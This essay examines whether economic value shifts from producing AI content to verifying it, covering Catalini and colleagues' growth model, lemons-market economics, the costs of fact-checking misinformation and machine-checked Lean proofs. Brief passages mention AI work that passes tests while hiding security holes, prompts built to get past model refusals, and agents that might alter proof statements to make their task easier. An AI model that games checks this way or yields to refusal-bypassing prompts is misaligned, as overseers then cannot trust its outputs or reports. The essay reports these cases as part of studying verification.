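# Where economic value moves when AI makes content nearly free: from producing to checking

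## The claim that value moves from making to checking

Generative AI produces text, code, images and analysis for a small fraction of what a person would charge for the same work. It has lowered the marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit. For a bakery, the marginal cost of a loaf is the flour, the energy and a few minutes of labour. It doesn't include the oven, because the baker pays the same for the oven however many loaves it bakes. Training an AI model is expensive, like buying the oven, but each further output "costs almost nothing at the margin", according to *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026).

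The drop is easiest to see in software. *The State of AI and Software Engineering* (Aslanyan, 2026) reports that the cost of a working line of code fell further and faster between 2024 and 2026 than at any earlier time in the field's history. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by a developer of the proof-checking language Lean, describes how the AI company Anthropic used parallel AI agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The job took two weeks and cost under $20,000 for 100,000 lines, or less than 20 cents a line.

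People who make content for a living will find it harder to charge for making it. Some economists and writers think the money will go to checking instead. Checking, or verification, means finding out whether an output is correct, safe or authentic. Generation means producing the output.

Three business-school researchers, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), make the fullest statement of this claim in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that the price of any work whose results a machine can measure will fall toward the cost of the computing power, while "rents migrate to what remains scarce". They list three scarce things: reliable records of what is true, cryptographic provenance (a tamper-resistant record of who or what made an output), and the willingness to cover the loss if an output turns out to be wrong. In an interview with Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able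 to verify its outputs*, Catalini calls the last of these "liability as a service" and expects the profits to go to companies that can underwrite the risks. His own research centres on blockchain technology, which may explain why cryptography is on the list.

Writers on publishing make a looser version of the argument. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, expects human judgment to move from production to "verification, curation, and contextualization", while routine documents become nearly free and highly trusted work commands a premium. Baron (2026), in *When Content Is Free, Trust Is the Product*, writes that a publisher's credibility is worth more once production costs nothing. Baron was writing for O'Reilly, a technical publisher that sells this credibility, so this is a sales argument as well as an economic one. In software, the Lean essay predicts that verification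 "will be a decisive advantage".

### Two claims

This section covers two claims. The first is that checking becomes the scarce and well-paid input once generation is nearly free. The second is that buyers will pay for enough good checking. The first can be true without the second. For example, a few excellent checkers could grow rich while most output is released unread. Assurance is the general name for audits, certificates, ratings and reviews sold to create justified trust. The industry that sells it might also be large and profitable while its main product is superficial assurance, meaning checks that yield a pass without much chance of catching a fault.

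Catalini and colleagues predict large rents for those who verify. They also predict, with open worry, that deploying unverified systems becomes "privately rational", because the firm that skips the check keeps the gain while other people carry much of the risk. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, since if skipping the check is profitable, it is not obvious who hires all the checkers. Part of their answer is liability rules that make firms bear the losses they cause, which amounts to conceding that the market might not create enough demand for checking by itself.

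### Complements, rent and attention

The first claim rests on an old idea in economics. Two goods are complements when people use them together, so that a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. If flights to a small island become very cheap, more people visit and the price of a hotel room goes up. A hotelier who would have stayed in business at $80 a night now gets $200. Economists call the extra $120 rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use.

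Rent lasts only as long as the scarcity does. If anyone can build a hotel, new ones will open until the price drifts back toward $80. So the claim about checking holds only if checking is a complement of generation, something buyers want alongside it, and the supply of checking is hard to expand. Catalini and colleagues largely assume both conditions in their growth model, where checking is the scarce input. In rival accounts, the money goes to whoever owns the models, the computing infrastructure or the route to the customer.

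Checking is hard to expand, according to the usual explanation, because it uses up human attention. People often cite the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 essay on information-rich organisations, which Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length. Simon argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, just as a growing population of rabbits consumes lettuce.

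Simon also concluded that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He told friends to work out what a newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. Nobody pays readers for that time, so scarce attention can just as easily lead to unpaid work for readers as to income for professional checkers.

He also argued that a new information system helps an organisation only if it absorbs more information than it emits, for example by condensing a thousand documents into ten. A tool that turns ten documents into a thousand fails this test, however good each document is.

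### Ten reports a week

Suppose a team drafts 10 reports a week and can check 10. Its clients pay $1,000 for a checked report and refuse unchecked ones. Assume every report passes its check. The team can't sell more reports unless it increases both drafting and checking.

Now AI raises drafting to 1,000 a week while checking stays at 10.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per week | 10 | 1,000 |
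| Checks per week | 10 | 10 |
| Reports sold | 10 | 10 |
| Worth of one more draft | $0 | $0 |
| Worth of one more check | $0 | $1,000 |

Drafting has grown a hundredfold, but sales haven't changed. Another draft wouldn't add to sales, because 990 drafts already go unread, but another check would let the team sell one of them for $1,000. Since the draft cost almost nothing, the team would pay a checker nearly the whole $1,000, which illustrates the first claim. That pay falls to the ordinary price of a checker's time if the team can easily hire more checkers; otherwise, checkers earn a rent.

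Something like this pile-up is happening. Baron reports that people at O'Reilly have received perhaps ten times as many documents in recent months, many of them plans and proposals that look smart at a glance. According to Anthropic figures cited in Osmani's *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), the company's typical engineer merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Osmani, who helps build a coding tool, says nobody reads eight times as much code carefully.

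But checking did not stay at 10 there either, because an automated reviewer now looks at nearly every change. When Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused earlier incidents on claude.ai, it found that this kind of review would have stopped about one in three. That is a lot, but the other two thirds would still have got through.

In some kinds of work, machines may remove the limit almost entirely. Formal verification means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, then having a small, trusted program check the proof line by line. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make such proofs vastly cheaper. The Lean essay describes an early case in which a general-purpose AI, with minimal human guidance, rewrote the widely used compression library zlib and proved that, for data under a gigabyte, decompressing a compressed file always gives back the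 original. Catalini and colleagues object that using AI to check AI breeds false confidence, since both systems share the same blind spots. That is a fair objection to having an AI review code, but it applies much less to a proof checker, which is not an AI and rejects any invalid step. People still have to decide what the specification should be.

Cheap proof would benefit anyone who uses software, but it would weaken the case that checkers will be rich. The Lean essay says, "The value is not in the verification workforce." It predicts that the gain will come from what firms can do with verified products, such as getting a new chip design out in weeks.

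### What a buyer will pay for a check

If the clients in the ten-report example instead paid the same price for unchecked reports as for checked ones, the team could sell as many unchecked AI drafts as clients would buy. Checks would be just as scarce as before, but another check would add nothing to what the team earns. The checker would therefore earn nothing extra, and the team might well let its checkers go.

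Something scarce earns income only if someone is willing to pay for it. The verification budget is the most that a buyer or user will spend on having an output checked, and it can be small. Suppose a sound report is worth $1,000 to a client, a faulty one is worth nothing, and one draft in ten is faulty. An unchecked report is then worth $900 on average. A report that has passed a perfect check is worth $1,000, so the check adds $100. If competition among AI drafters has pushed the price of an unchecked report close to zero, the client will pay only about $100 for a checked one, because an unchecked one provides $900 of expected value almost for free. Most of the old $1,000 price now stays with the client. A check that catches only half the faults adds less than $50.

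The checking budget grows when faults do more harm, so a report whose errors could bring down a bridge is worth a great deal of checking. The budget shrinks as AI drafts get better, which is a problem for the claim that better AI makes checkers richer.

*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) states a similar condition formally. Let *g* be the evaluator's ability to tell good work from bad, from 0 (no ability) to 1 (perfect), let Δ*q* be the difference in value between the two, and let *c*ᵥ be the cost of inspecting one item. Evaluators stop inspecting once

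*g* × Δ*q* < *c*ᵥ.

AI output that resembles careful work lowers *g*, so the left side can fall below the right even if the cost of inspection hasn't risen. If that happens, good and bad work earn the same pooled reward, and people who find good work expensive to produce leave the market.

Verifying software was expensive long before AI. Proving the correctness of seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years. Kleppmann writes that for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proof that would remove them. He adds that bugs are partly an externality, since the developer decides how much to spend on preventing them but the users suffer from them.

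All of this assumes that the buyer knows how often reports are faulty, but for many goods the buyer can't know even that. When a driver pays a mechanic to replace a gearbox and the car then runs, the driver can't tell whether it might have run anyway. Economists call this a credence good, one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, a term from a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. A market forecast or a legal opinion is often a credence good too.

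When sellers know the quality of what they are selling and buyers don't, those with good products may leave the market, a problem called adverse selection. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account, using second-hand cars. Every car in its example is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at one price. At any price, owners sell only if their cars are worth less than that to them. If quality is spread evenly from zero upward, the average car on offer is worth half the price to its owner and three quarters of the price to a buyer. This is true at every price, so no one buys and the market disappears.

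The milder version in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) has just two grades of product and applies directly to reports. Suppose a good report is worth $1,000 to buyers and a careful author needs $600 to write one. Buyers who can't tell good reports from worthless ones will pay the average value of the pool. Once more than four in ten are worthless, that average drops below $600 and the careful author stops writing. Cheap generation can push a market past this point just by adding bad reports.

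Akerlof noted that merchants who can identify a good car and guarantee it may profit by as much as the whole gap between what the owner would accept and what the buyer would pay. This is the first claim, made 56 years earlier. The gap is an upper limit, and merchants earn less if they have competitors or if nobody believes their guarantee.

Sellers can also try to prove their quality through a costly signal, an action that is more expensive or difficult for low-quality sellers than for high-quality ones. Michael Spence's example was education. Suppose a degree raises lifetime pay by $40,000, and getting it costs an able student $30,000 in fees and effort but a less able one $50,000. Only the able student enrols, so employers can treat the degree as a sign of ability even if students learn nothing from the course. If a new tool cuts the cost to $5,000 for both, both enrol and employers can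 no longer use the degree to judge ability. Polished, well-organised prose probably used to work a bit like this, since people who understood their subject found it easier to write, but now everyone can produce it easily.

The remaining option is outside checkers. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* summarises Darby and Karni's work as giving three conditions under which formal verification institutions appear: a large gap between claimed and verifiable quality, a market big enough to cover the fixed costs of certification, and buyers who can coordinate. The paper argues that AI brings all three together in markets for human-made work. The first condition seems to be met, but the third is harder to believe when thousands of scattered clients each have $100 at stake. Even where such institutions appear, a client who cannot judge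 a report can seldom judge how well it was inspected, so checking is a credence good too.

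## A growth model in which checking is the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues start from explicit assumptions and try to derive the shift in value from making to checking. In their model, machines keep getting cheaper while human checkers don't, and most of the predictions follow from how those two costs change relative to each other.

This model sorts tasks by whether someone can record and grade the results, whereas economists who study automation usually sort them by whether they are routine. Wu (2026) sums up the idea in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a set of slides for a California state senator's town hall: "If it can be measured, it can be industrialized." On this view, requiring a long and expensive education doesn't protect a job. In Farsight's interview *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini lists legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage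 among the exposed kinds of work.

### Two costs and four kinds of work

Imagine numbering every task in the economy from 0 to 1, starting with the easiest to automate. Tidying a spreadsheet might be task 0.1 and negotiating a merger task 0.9. The cost to automate task i is

c_A(i) = i / K_C

K_C stands for computing power and the reusable knowledge that makes it effective. Doubling K_C halves the cost of automating each task. A firm automates a task once this cost drops below w, the wage it would otherwise pay a person.

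The cost to verify task i is

c_H(i) = w × t_fb(i) / S_nm

Here w is again the wage. The feedback latency, t_fb, is how long it takes to learn whether a result is good. A compiler rejects faulty code in milliseconds, but a bad start-up investment can take years to show. S_nm, or S for short, is the stock of human experience. More experience lowers the cost because an experienced checker can often predict the outcome without waiting for it.

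The model makes the cost proportional to years of waiting because whoever approves a result remains responsible for it until it proves right or wrong. This holds even when the review itself is quick, as when an investor reads a business plan in an afternoon. c_H is therefore closer to the price of a guarantee than the price of an inspection.

Someone buys the check only if c_H(i) is below B, the verification budget. Comparing each cost with its limit gives four regimes.

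| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: machines do the work and people can check it | Runaway risk zone: machines do the work and people can't afford to check it |
| **Expensive to automate** | Artisan zone: people do the work and others can check it | Pure tacit zone: people do the work and others can't afford to check it |

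The share of tasks in the top row is m_A, and the share in the left-hand column is m_H. The verifiable share, s_v, counts only tasks in the safe industrial zone. The measurability gap, Δm, is m_A − m_H, the share of tasks machines can do minus the share that is affordable to check.

### The race in numbers

Suppose w = 1 and t_fb(i) = 4i, so that mistakes in harder tasks take longer to surface. (These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.) Let K_C = 0.5, S = 2 and B = 1 at the start. Automating task i then costs 2i, and so does checking it. For every task up to i = 0.5, automating costs less than the wage and checking is within the budget. Machines do half of all tasks, and people can check all of that work.

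| | K_C | S | B | Automated | Affordable to check | Automated but unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Computing power doubles | 1 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Expertise then halves | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% | 75% |
| Budget then doubles | 1 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

When computing power doubles, machines take over the other half of the tasks, but the cost of checking stays the same, so half of what firms deploy is unchecked. If expertise then falls to 1, checking task i costs 4i, and firms can afford to check only a quarter of tasks. Doubling the budget raises that share back to half.

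Better monitoring tools could make as many tasks affordable to check as the larger budget does. If they halve the feedback latency, a check costs 2i again, and half of all tasks are affordable to check at the old budget. But better tools raise income less. If every check sells at cost, total spending on checks doubles with the better tools and quadruples with the larger budget. Once tools are good enough to make every task affordable to check, further improvements only reduce total spending.

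The gap can understate the risk. Suppose the tasks that are easiest to automate are the ones whose mistakes stay hidden longest, as might be true of diet advice. With t_fb(i) = 4(1 − i) and the starting values, machines do the tasks below 0.5, and people can afford to check only the tasks above 0.5. The gap is zero, yet nobody checks anything the machines do. The authors know this, and say that the risk comes from tasks that are automated but unchecked. They use the gap as a rough gauge because they expect automation to outrun affordable checking in general.

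### How the stock of expertise runs down

So far, S has fallen only because the example said so. The authors' explanation is what they call the missing junior loop. People learn to check work by doing it, and the routine work that juniors learn on is also the easiest to automate. In the core model, experience changes each year by

T_m + T_sim − d × S

where T_m is the time people spend on measurable work, T_sim is the time they spend on simulated practice, and d is the rate at which experience is lost. Experience settles where the gains equal the losses, at (T_m + T_sim) / d.

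If people spend a fifth of their time on measurable work, do no simulated practice, and lose a tenth of their experience a year, S settles at 2. If AI then takes on half of that work, S falls toward 1, as in the table above, but slowly. After ten years S is still about 1.37, and people can still check about a third of all tasks. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves their salaries immediately, while the shortage of checkers develops years later and affects its competitors too.

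*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* similarly predicts that as fewer juniors gain deep experience, the pool of evaluators will shrink and the cost of checking each item will rise, even in fields where checking works well today. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes two related models in which AI use erodes what people know. In one, by Caosun and Aral, a decision-maker weighs the immediate gain from AI against the loss of a worker's skill. In the other, by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, AI replaces the effort that produces general knowledge, so that knowledge can vanish even though everyone gets good personal advice.

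The mechanism is plausible, but the size of the effect is unknown. Catalini and colleagues assume, rather than derive, that automation reduces measurable human work. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) reports that the evidence on junior hiring is mixed.

Their remedy is more simulated practice, something like a flight simulator for lawyers or engineers. In the example, spending a tenth of people's time on it would bring S back to 2. MIT Sloan's press release *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that AI practice could compress years of work experience into months. But the paper acknowledges that a computer that can simulate a task perfectly can also automate it, so simulators can train people up to the frontier of knowledge but not beyond it. Simulators are therefore least useful for the work on which human checkers are supposed to stay scarce.

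Senior experts face a different problem, which the authors call the codifier's curse. When a lawyer marks up an AI-written contract, the corrections show the AI developer what the machine got wrong and become training data, which lowers the cost of automating that kind of contract. The lawyer might prefer to keep this knowledge private, but another lawyer will sell it if this one doesn't. Checking therefore pays well for a while, but it eventually removes the demand for more checking. This feedback isn't part of the core equations, in which computing power grows at a rate set outside the model.

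Firms could also replace human checkers with AI. In the model, a check costs the lower of the human cost and ξ / K_C, where ξ is how much computing a check takes. If ξ = 1 and K_C reaches 2, an AI check costs 0.5 for any task, which is within the original budget of 1. The apparent verifiable share then jumps to 100%, but the true share is lower if the checking AI misses the same errors that the working AI makes.

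To represent this, the authors use a variable for alignment, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely AI systems do what people intend. Human steering and checking raise it, and the measurability gap wears it down. It settles at

T_nm / (T_nm + η × Δm)

where T_nm is the human time spent on steering and checking and η is how sensitive alignment is to the gap. With η = 1 and a gap of 0.5, alignment settles at about 0.17 if people spend a tenth of their time on this work and at 0.5 if they spend half. When AI checks AI, the authors multiply η by a penalty "much greater than 1" for shared errors.

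The warning doesn't quite follow from the equations. If AI checks bring the gap down to zero, the penalty is multiplied by zero and alignment doesn't suffer. The warning follows only if the gap in the formula is the true gap, and the model has no separate symbol for that. The authors also don't estimate the penalty. Their advice to check work with models of a different lineage from the one that did it seems sensible however large the penalty is.

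### Why each firm checks too little

Unchecked work does damage in the model when the AI is also misaligned. The authors write the damage as

X_A = (1 − alignment) × (1 − s_v) × L_a

where L_a is the amount of AI labour in use and s_v now means the checked share of that labour. With alignment and s_v both at 0.5, a quarter of all AI labour does damage. The authors call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the bad work passes for good work at first. One of their examples is a program that passes all its tests but contains a hidden security hole.

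Each firm then decides how much to check. Extra checking gets more expensive as the firm does more of it, and the firm bears only a fraction of the harm its unchecked work causes. A profit-seeking firm stops where the cost of the last bit of checking equals the firm's fraction of the harm it prevents, which is the first-order condition. To do what is best for everyone, the firm would have to count all of the harm.

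Suppose the first hour of checking costs $10, the second $20, the third $30 and so on, and each hour prevents $100 of harm. Society gains from checking up to the tenth hour. A firm that bears a tenth of the harm saves only $10 per hour of checking, so it stops after one. The nine hours it skips would have cost $540 and prevented $900 of harm. If the firm bore none of the harm, it wouldn't check at all.

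Checking also produces knowledge that other firms can use. A company that discovers a new type of failure pays for the discovery, but its rivals can copy the test that catches it. This makes each firm even more inclined to wait for someone else to do the work.

This result applies the standard economics of pollution to AI, and it is the most solid in the paper. It doesn't depend on how fast computing power grows or on any limit to human attention.

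### Where the income goes

Catalini and colleagues expect the rents to go to reliable data, provenance and insurance. The reliable data they have in mind is mainly records of failure. A law firm's finished contracts can teach an AI what a contract looks like, but general-purpose models will learn that anyway. The firm's rejected drafts, and a partner's reasons for rejecting them, are much harder for a competitor to get. Old banks and insurers have decades of such records, so Catalini and colleagues think these companies may do better than newer ones with more advanced software.

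Provenance should command a premium because it saves buyers some of the work of checking. The authors extend this argument to "human-made" as a luxury label. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* is more cautious and predicts that human work will become a status good only where it is scarce, visible and verifiable by institutions. A portrait could meet those conditions, but a tax return probably would not.

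The most ambitious prediction is that software companies will stop selling tools and start selling insured results, promising to pay if a result is wrong. MIT Sloan advises investors to value such firms by their ability to absorb risk. A firm needs a lot of capital to make that promise credible, and the authors expect the best experts to cluster in a few large "underwriters of record".

Most of this is income for the owners of data and capital. Ordinary checkers do badly. The authors include specialist validators among the workers whose wages fall toward the cost of computing, because their corrections train their replacements. The premium goes to a shrinking group of top experts.

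Even the experts' position is less secure than it looks. In the paper's career advice, "liability underwriters" earn their living where work is easy to automate and hard to check. In the core model, this is the runaway risk zone, where a check costs more than anyone will pay, so the underwriters have no customers until the budget rises. The authors reply that experts will find work where failures are costly to the firm, as in healthcare, finance and defence. They regard most fields with long feedback times, including corporate strategy and venture capital, as economically unverifiable.

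### What the prediction depends on

Whether anyone pays for checking depends on the budget B, which is fixed in the core model and explained only in an extension. There, a firm picks the budget that minimises the sum of its checking costs and what it must pay for damage from unchecked work. The budget rises when the firm faces more liability or deploys more AI, and falls when AI is better aligned. With no liability, it is at the minimum. The paper says that liability rules, compulsory insurance and similar measures "create the economic demand for verification". The forecast about income therefore depends partly on what courts, regulators and insurers do.

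When Farsight asked how human checking can keep up, Catalini said, "We create an economy that pays for trust". The model shows why firms might not reach that goal without help. The first practical step the paper proposes for governments is a liability regime. Catalini also mentions liability in the interview, but his four priorities for policymakers are retraining, open-source models, public data on what is true, and better conditions for start-ups.

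The model also makes the strong assumption that only checked AI labour counts toward output. An unchecked report adds nothing, even if it is flawless, whereas in the earlier example an unchecked report was worth $900 to the client. If alignment were perfect and s_v were 0.5, half of all AI labour would do no harm but would also add nothing to output.

But firms have a reason to skip checks only if unchecked work sells. The paper argues that it sells now and fails later, after it has passed the automated tests and brought in revenue, and calls this "counterfeit utility". This is coherent, but it means checkers earn more only once buyers have learned to distrust unchecked work. Buyers learn slowest in fields where feedback takes years, which are also the fields where checking is most expensive in the model.

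Suppose buyers do learn. The production function, which is the equation that turns labour into output, still doesn't give checkers a growing share of income. It multiplies two kinds of labour:

L_nm^(1−α) × L_m^α

L_m is measurable work, by people or by checked AI. L_nm is human steering and checking, weighted by experience. If α is one half and measurable work grows a hundredfold, the combined labour grows tenfold, even with the same number of checkers. (In the ten-report example, a hundredfold increase in drafts added nothing to sales.)

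Leaving capital aside, competitive pay for an hour of steering and checking would also rise tenfold, while pay for a unit of measurable work would fall by 90%. But total income would grow tenfold too, so those who steer and check would still receive half of it. This formula always gives fixed shares. For checking's share to rise, the authors would need a formula in which measurable work is a poorer substitute for checking. They say they chose this one because it is easy to work with.

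Whether human checking is the slow part remains an open question. MIT Sloan describes the time a person needs to check AI work as "fixed by biology". The limit is less strict in the model, since better tools can reduce t_fb and practice can raise S. Catalini tells Farsight that monitoring tools should work like a cockpit, condensing what AI systems do into a few signals that a skilled person can audit. He also expects brain-computer interfaces to help eventually, but that is a speculative basis for a labour-market forecast.

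*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a theory of how companies buy AI services, distinguishes two reasons why work might be hard to check. Some work requires professional judgment or knowledge of the context. Other work is hard to check only because nobody has built the tools, and should become easier to check as the tools improve. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a set of tests, Catalini and colleagues count it as measurable work and no longer as part of the scarce input. The checking that remains is therefore slow and human partly by definition.

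Catalini also doesn't expect the human advantage to last. He says machines will match human intuition about unfamiliar situations in less than a decade, though he expects people to augment themselves in the meantime. If he is right about the machines, a young professional who trains as a checker today could lose that advantage well before mid-career.

The authors only sketch their account of the market for checking and leave the full formal treatment to an updated version of the paper. One of the sketches can reverse a central result of the core model, that more expertise makes checking cheaper. In this extension, experts' wages rise faster than their experience. If doubling S from 1 to 2 halves the time a check takes but quadruples the wage, the check costs twice as much. With t_fb(i) = 4i and B = 1, the share of tasks that people can afford to check then falls from a quarter to an eighth,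 instead of rising to a half as in the core model. The authors call this a "verification cost disease". They use the same symbol for one expert's experience and for the whole economy's, so it is hard to tell when each effect should dominate.

In *Import AI 447*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark enjoyed the paper's ideas but suspected that the economic theory was there "for the performance of theory". He also wondered whether an AI had written some of it, though he said there was no way to know. His complaint is unfair to the result on under-checking, but it fits some of the formal propositions. One proves that a bigger checking budget allows more tasks to be checked, which follows from the definition of a budget.

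The authors haven't fitted the model to data. They cite studies of employment and AI performance, but they don't estimate how long feedback takes in different jobs, how quickly expertise fades or what firms will pay for a check. The model can show what happens if the cost of checking falls more slowly than the cost of making, but not whether this is happening or in which kinds of work.

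## What checking costs compared with making

Researchers have begun to measure the costs of making and checking, and the results differ a lot between kinds of work.

### Fact-checking an AI-written article

In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) priced the writing and checking of misinformation. They asked seven AI models for false or misleading articles on 60 topics in areas such as health, politics and finance. Half the articles were to be inventions and half distorted versions of real news stories. The researchers tried seven ways of prompting each model, some designed to get past its refusals, for a total of 5,880 attempts.

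An AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for evidence on each article's claims and checked whether the people and institutions named in the article were real. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much.

| Model that wrote the article | Writing (cents) | Checking (cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
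| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Average of all seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

The ratio varies mainly because the cost of writing does. The most expensive model costs over 30 times as much as the cheapest to write an article, while a check costs between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote it. The ratio of 169 to 1 is therefore mostly due to the low price of Grok 4.1 Fast.

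Web search makes up nearly two thirds of the checking bill. A model can make up an article without looking anything up, but a checker has to find outside evidence. Huang and colleagues priced each search at 2.5 cents, which implies between four and five searches per article. Even if searches were free, a check would still cost 6.4 cents, because the agent has to read what it finds and reason about it. (The writing costs come from actual charges, while the checking costs are estimates from the number of searches and the length of the agent's transcripts.)

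But someone on $30 an hour earns 18 cents in about 21 seconds. In the earlier example, a perfect check on a $1,000 report was worth $100 to the client, so an 18-cent check would be worth buying even if it caught only one fault in a hundred. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that checking is too expensive to buy or that checkers will be well paid.

The ratio of checking costs to writing costs matters more when different people pay them. Writing a million of these articles would cost about $14,500, while a platform would have to spend about $179,000 to check them all.

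The 18 cents pays for an attempt at checking, which may not establish whether a claim is true. The agent could search only the public web, so it couldn't resolve claims that needed an expert or private data. Some of the fabricated articles attributed such claims to real government agencies. The distorted news stories posed a different problem because many of their claims were true. Stories distorted by one method still scored 83% for factual support, only 14 points below the originals.

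### What each reader has to redo

Scientific papers are harder to check than news articles. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) breaks the job into parts. A careful reader has to identify the main claims, the evidence for each, and the author's unstated assumptions. The reader must then decide whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the methods suited the question, while keeping track of limitations and contradictions. Judging whether a paper is new or important can be quicker, because an expert can often form a first opinion from the abstract and a figure.

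The author works out how the argument fits together once, but every reader has to reconstruct it. Ma blames prose for much of the reader's work. The author has something like a diagram in mind, with lines from each claim to its evidence, but turns it into paragraphs that don't show those lines. If AI wrote the paper, there may never have been a diagram for the reader to reconstruct.

Ma proposes that authors publish the diagram, which he calls a blueprint, alongside the paper. This would make the claims, evidence and assumptions easier to find. A blueprint can show that a claim rests on a certain experiment, but the reader still has to decide whether the experiment was any good, and repeating it would cost as much as ever.

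Suppose a careful reader spends two hours reconstructing a paper's argument and one hour judging it. Suppose also that the author can spend five hours making a blueprint that cuts the reconstruction to half an hour. If 20 people read the paper carefully, the blueprint saves them 30 hours. If only two do, it saves them three hours, less than the five it took to make. The author does the extra work while the readers get the benefit, which Ma says is largely why earlier schemes of this kind stalled. He hopes AI agents will now do much of the structuring. He has built a prototype, but describes the saving as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

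Ma doubts that better AI will solve the problem by itself. He argues that a checker has to deal with each paper separately, while a better generator lets one person produce many. This isn't convincing, because a generator also has to write each paper separately, and a computer can check many at once. His better reason is that paper mills, which sell fake research, will keep using any cheap system whose output gets past the reviewers.

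### Proofs a computer can check

The cost of checking has fallen fastest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to or partial progress on 372 open problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two relied on. Another 14 needed repairs, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal for research at this level.

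None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with code in Lean, the proof-checking language. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, puts the share of manuscripts with some Lean code at around 45%. Leech and colleagues give 42% for complete proofs, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, says about a third had formal proofs. The figures probably differ partly because the sources counted different things.

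As with a program's specification, a person still has to confirm that the statement Lean has checked is the right one. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. Xena gives a Lean version that looks correct but is false because it lets a, b and c be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement, although nobody could prove it.

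A correct proof of something other than the advertised result is harder to notice. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

The remaining human work can be tiny or very large. One of the OpenAI papers runs to 199 pages and proves a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced. Its Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, so Leech and colleagues see little room for cheating. By contrast, the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math formalised this autumn, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met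 anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups.

Writing the Lean code used to be the expensive step, and AI now does that too. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports turning a 145-page paper of his into 270,000 lines of checked code in about 36 hours, using AI subscriptions that cost $200 a month. He has a cheap model do most of the writing, which it gets about 80% right, and stronger models repair the rest. This is reasonable because Lean rejects every invalid step. He also freezes the main statements at the start so that the AI agents can't make the job easier by changing what they have to prove.

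The cost of checking a proof by machine is still falling, and it no longer seems to be much higher than the cost of finding the proof. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's AI agents needed 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use on their own papers. For comparison, Leech and colleagues guess, very roughly, that finding each OpenAI result took $100 to $1,000 of computing.

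The machine check can also be stricter than peer review. While formalising the classification, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

A month before OpenAI's release, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said that understanding is still scarce in the subject. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for insight. They argue that an AI's ideas will never come fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop them, connect them to earlier work and teach them to students.

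Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He accepts that understanding is the point of mathematics but says that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups was already too long for any one person to absorb fully before AI arrived.

Either way, the medallists are describing explanation and teaching, not checking. If they are right, these are now the scarce work because generation and checking have both become cheap. The declaration doesn't propose a way to pay for them.

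### Code review

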